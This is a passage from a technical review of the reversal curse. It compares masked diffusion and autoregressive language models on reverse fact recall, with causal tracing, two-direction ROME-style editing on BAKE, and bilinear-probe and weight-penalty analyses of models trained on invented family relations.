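The theory agrees with the two-entry findings. Masked training works because it trains two links from the same sentence at different times. Each link works on both sides of a gap, but neither turns into the other. If masking never hides the subject, training never builds the link from B to A, as in the experiments where reversal fell to zero.

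To test the theory, the team trained one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital, with zeros in the other positions. They then put the capital first and asked for the lowercase letter. The masked model got 34–56% right, depending on sequence length, compared with more than 96% in the original order. A one-layer autoregressive model got none right.

Changing how the masked model represents position had a large effect. With sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was:

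- 11.5% when the model added position to each token's vector, so that what it learned about a capital depended on where the capital stood
- 43.1% with rotary encoding, which is common in large models and rotates the vectors that attention compares
- 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a number based on distance to the attention score.

The last two methods both keep $Y$ independent of position. The difference between them suggests that the rotary model had often learned the link but did not attend strongly enough to the capital when it was on the other side.

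The same team fine-tuned larger models on facts in one order and tested them with the order reversed. The table gives exact-match accuracy on the reverse queries.

| Model | Type | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent | T-REx facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Masked diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream-7B | Masked diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Autoregressive | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
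| Qwen-2.5-7B | Autoregressive | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Autoregressive | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Llama's 15.9% may include celebrities whose parents it had already learned. Dream may score lower on T-REx because its developers started from an autoregressive model. While LLaDA trained on one order, the probability it assigned to the right answer in the other order rose steadily but stayed below the probability in the trained order. The theory covers only one layer and does not explain how a model learns that "son" can be the inverse of "mother".

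### Looking up a fact from the visible entity

Causal tracing shows where larger masked models do the lookup. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* adapts the method by replacing the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise, as earlier work did. In LLaDA-8B, the early layers at the subject's tokens were again the important ones. Restoring the output of the first attention layer recovered 24% of the lost effect, and restoring the next eight MLP layers recovered 78%. Restoring both recovered 94%.

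The researchers then restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in the first layer. The layer kept 84% of its effect when these tokens could attend only to the words of the relation, but only 21% when they could attend only to one another. So the hidden state at "Paris" already contains some information about the question before the MLP layers look up a fact there, unlike in an autoregressive model given the same sentence.

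A retrieval experiment supports this reading. The researchers used the hidden states over entities to search a collection of facts that covered four relations for each entity. When they subtracted what the first attention layer had copied from the relation's words, the search still found the right entity every time but chose the relation no better than chance. Inserting another relation's signal steered the search towards that relation.

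Park and Jo found a weaker early peak in masked diffusion models than in autoregressive ones, even after grouping facts by how confidently the model predicted them. They conclude that recall is more spread out in the masked models.

The tracing study also traced recall from the object, which work on autoregressive models had not done. For 156 facts, the researchers kept the object visible and masked the subject in the middle of the prompt. The object's tokens now had the role that the subject's tokens had before. Restoring their hidden states in the early layers recovered more than 90% of the effect. MLP outputs in the first nine layers recovered about 90% at their peak, and the output of the first attention layer recovered about 45%. The words of the relation had almost no effect of their own. In the top layers, the effect came from the masked position instead.

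The MLP result is the most informative about the object side. Restoring an early hidden state gives the model little more than the object's identity. The MLP outputs contain what the layers computed from that identity, and restoring them was nearly enough to recover the prediction of a subject that the prompt did not mention. A pointer to the subject would have a similar effect, but the outputs might only identify the object in a form that later layers turn into the subject. The scores are also shares of the lost effect, so they do not show how often LLaDA named the right subject. LLaDA's original training hid both subjects and objects, probably in text that stated many of the facts in both orders. The experiment therefore shows that a model can look up facts from the object, but not what one-directional training would leave at the object.

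### Writing the reverse entry

If the two directions have separate entries, an editor should be able to write each one. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* tests this with a ROME-style editor on BAKE, the benchmark of reverse questions about edited facts. For the forward entry, the editor takes the key at the subject, as in ROME. For the reverse entry, it puts the new object into the sentence and hides the subject. It then takes the key at the object and finds a value that makes the model predict the subject.

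A stronger version fits each value to many masked variants of the sentence, including some that hide 40% or 70% of the relation's tokens. The table shows how often the model preferred the desired answer.

| Edit | LLaDA-8B, forward | LLaDA-8B, reverse | Dream-7B, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.35% | 20.26% |
| Forward entry only | 95.53% | 22.52% | 20.13% |
| Both entries | 97.04% | 42.03% | 72.97% |
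| Both entries, many masked variants | 98.49% | 63.24% | 83.57% |

The first row is above zero because the unedited models already preferred some of the desired answers. A forward edit left the reverse scores at that level, even though tokens in these models can attend in both directions. This architecture allows a link from object to subject, but the edit doesn't create one because it trains the model only to predict the object.

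The fraction of the edit that a query activates follows the same pattern. For reverse questions, adding a reverse key raised this fraction from 0.08 to 0.56, and the masked variants raised it only to 0.61. Yet the masked variants raised LLaDA's accuracy by another 21 points, so much of that gain probably came from a better value. Having more variants doesn't explain the gain, because a version with no more variants than the simpler edit did just as well.

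This tests lookup from the object, which the usual methods for editing autoregressive models don't do. The model can use an entry stored under the object to retrieve the subject. However, the editing method writes two entries by design, so its success shows that these models can work this way, but they may store facts learned in training differently.

The study also adds to doubts about BAKE's yes-or-no questions. LLaDA answered yes to 30.59% of them before any edit, whereas researchers had assumed a starting score of zero in published results for autoregressive editors.

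### One matrix for a relation and its inverse

The best candidate for a shared record comes from the autoregressive models in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* that could work out the missing parents in invented families. The probe that succeeded on these models scores a pair of people by $s^{\top} M_r\, o$, with one matrix for each relation. A single number is its own transpose, so

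$$s^{\top} M_r\, o = o^{\top} M_r^{\top} s$$

One matrix can therefore represent both a relation and its inverse. It can also produce a candidate answer in either direction, because the score measures how well $o$ matches $M_r^{\top}s$, or equivalently how well $s$ matches $M_r\,o$.

In a successful model, the probe worked best in layers 6–9 of 12. In the same layers, the transposed matrix for "husband" identified wives, and the transposed matrix for "sister" identified brothers. The product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" also identified fathers. A model that failed to infer the missing parents passed none of these tests.

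The researchers also tried two simpler probes, one that applied a linear map to the subject's state and one that added a fixed vector to it. In the successful models, fixed vectors worked only for husbands and wives, and linear maps did poorly. Linear maps worked well for some relations in a few of the failed models, as one would expect if those models had learned one-way lookups.

Editing the models gave more direct evidence of sharing. The team changed one woman's husband at a time by fine-tuning the MLP output weights of a single layer on the new statement. They made 50 such edits per model and repeated them at every layer. Nearly all the edits worked in the forward direction. In the successful models, the answers for the new husband's wife and the children's father usually changed too, but in the failed models they hardly changed.

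Across models, the accuracy of the best bilinear probe explained about 94% of the variation in how well edits spread ($R^2 = 0.939$). This is weaker support than it looks, because the models tended to either succeed or fail, and two such groups can produce a high correlation by themselves. The edits spread best from layers 1–4, below the layers where the probe worked best. The team suggests that an edit has to act where the model forms the structure, before later layers use it.

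Shared names cannot explain why the edits spread correctly in one group of models but not the other. A change to one person's entry could partly reach relatives through the names they share, but this was equally true in the models that failed.

It is less clear how a model would use the matrix to answer a question. The team suggests that attention heads compute the score, because attention also compares two vectors through a matrix. But a test prompt such as "Julian Scott Wall mother" names only one person, so a head has no second name to compare. The model must produce the mother's name from Julian's state. It may have separate weights for "son" and "mother" that it applies to every family, and training may have made them near transposes of each other. The model would then store each relation twice but each family's facts only once, in the vectors for its members. Coda-Forno and colleagues'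 tests, described above, could miss this arrangement because the states at the answer slot would still represent different people.

### Why these models succeeded

The models had unusually good conditions for learning to reverse facts. Half of the families illustrated every relation, and each missing fact followed from several others. For example, Julian's mother is the woman whose son is Julian, and also the wife of the man whose son is Julian. Every parent's name also appeared as an answer elsewhere, as somebody's husband or wife, so the models had learned to write it. The training text repeated each fact about 20,000 times, with the sentences in different orders. The shared family name left only three possible mothers or fathers, so a model that scored below 40% had probably learned little more than which family to choose from.

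Training on examples of inverse relations is not enough by itself to make a model answer in both directions. For the three-token facts, the training data included 39,800 of the 40,000 sentences, and models trained on next-token prediction still failed on the remaining 200. The penalty on large weights seems to matter a great deal. Every family model trained with a penalty below 1.0 failed, and above that level only some random seeds succeeded almost perfectly.

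Ma and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of the penalty, based on their one-layer model. They cite earlier work showing that it favours matrices with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tends to be low when its rows repeat a few patterns. A small example shows how this could fill in a missing direction. Let the columns stand for reading Alice and Bob, and the rows for producing them. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the lower-left entry to 1, and $x$ is the untrained link from Bob back to Alice. The first matrix below has only this fact. The second also has identity sentences, which link each name to itself:

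$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The nuclear norm of the first matrix is $1 + |x|$, so it is smallest when $x = 0$ and the reverse link stays empty. For the second, it is $\sqrt{5 - 2x + x^2}$ when $x$ is between 0 and 1. This falls from about 2.24 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 1$, then rises again for larger values. The simplest matrix that fits the training data now contains the reverse link, although no sentence stated it. (In the full analysis, training fixes how far each right answer must beat the others, not the exact entries.)

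Something similar may have happened in the family models, but neither team has tested this. In the small example, though, the penalty makes the model fill in a separate entry for the reverse link and does not merge it with the entry for the forward link.

It is unknown whether large language models contain bilinear structure, because the family models had 206 million parameters and learned only from lists of relatives. If large models do contain it, that would support the two-way storage that Calderon and colleagues propose. The BAKE results give some reason to doubt that they do. Fine-tuning one layer of LLaMA-2 7B on a new fact is much like the edits that spread through the family models, but it almost never produced the desired answer to an open reverse question.
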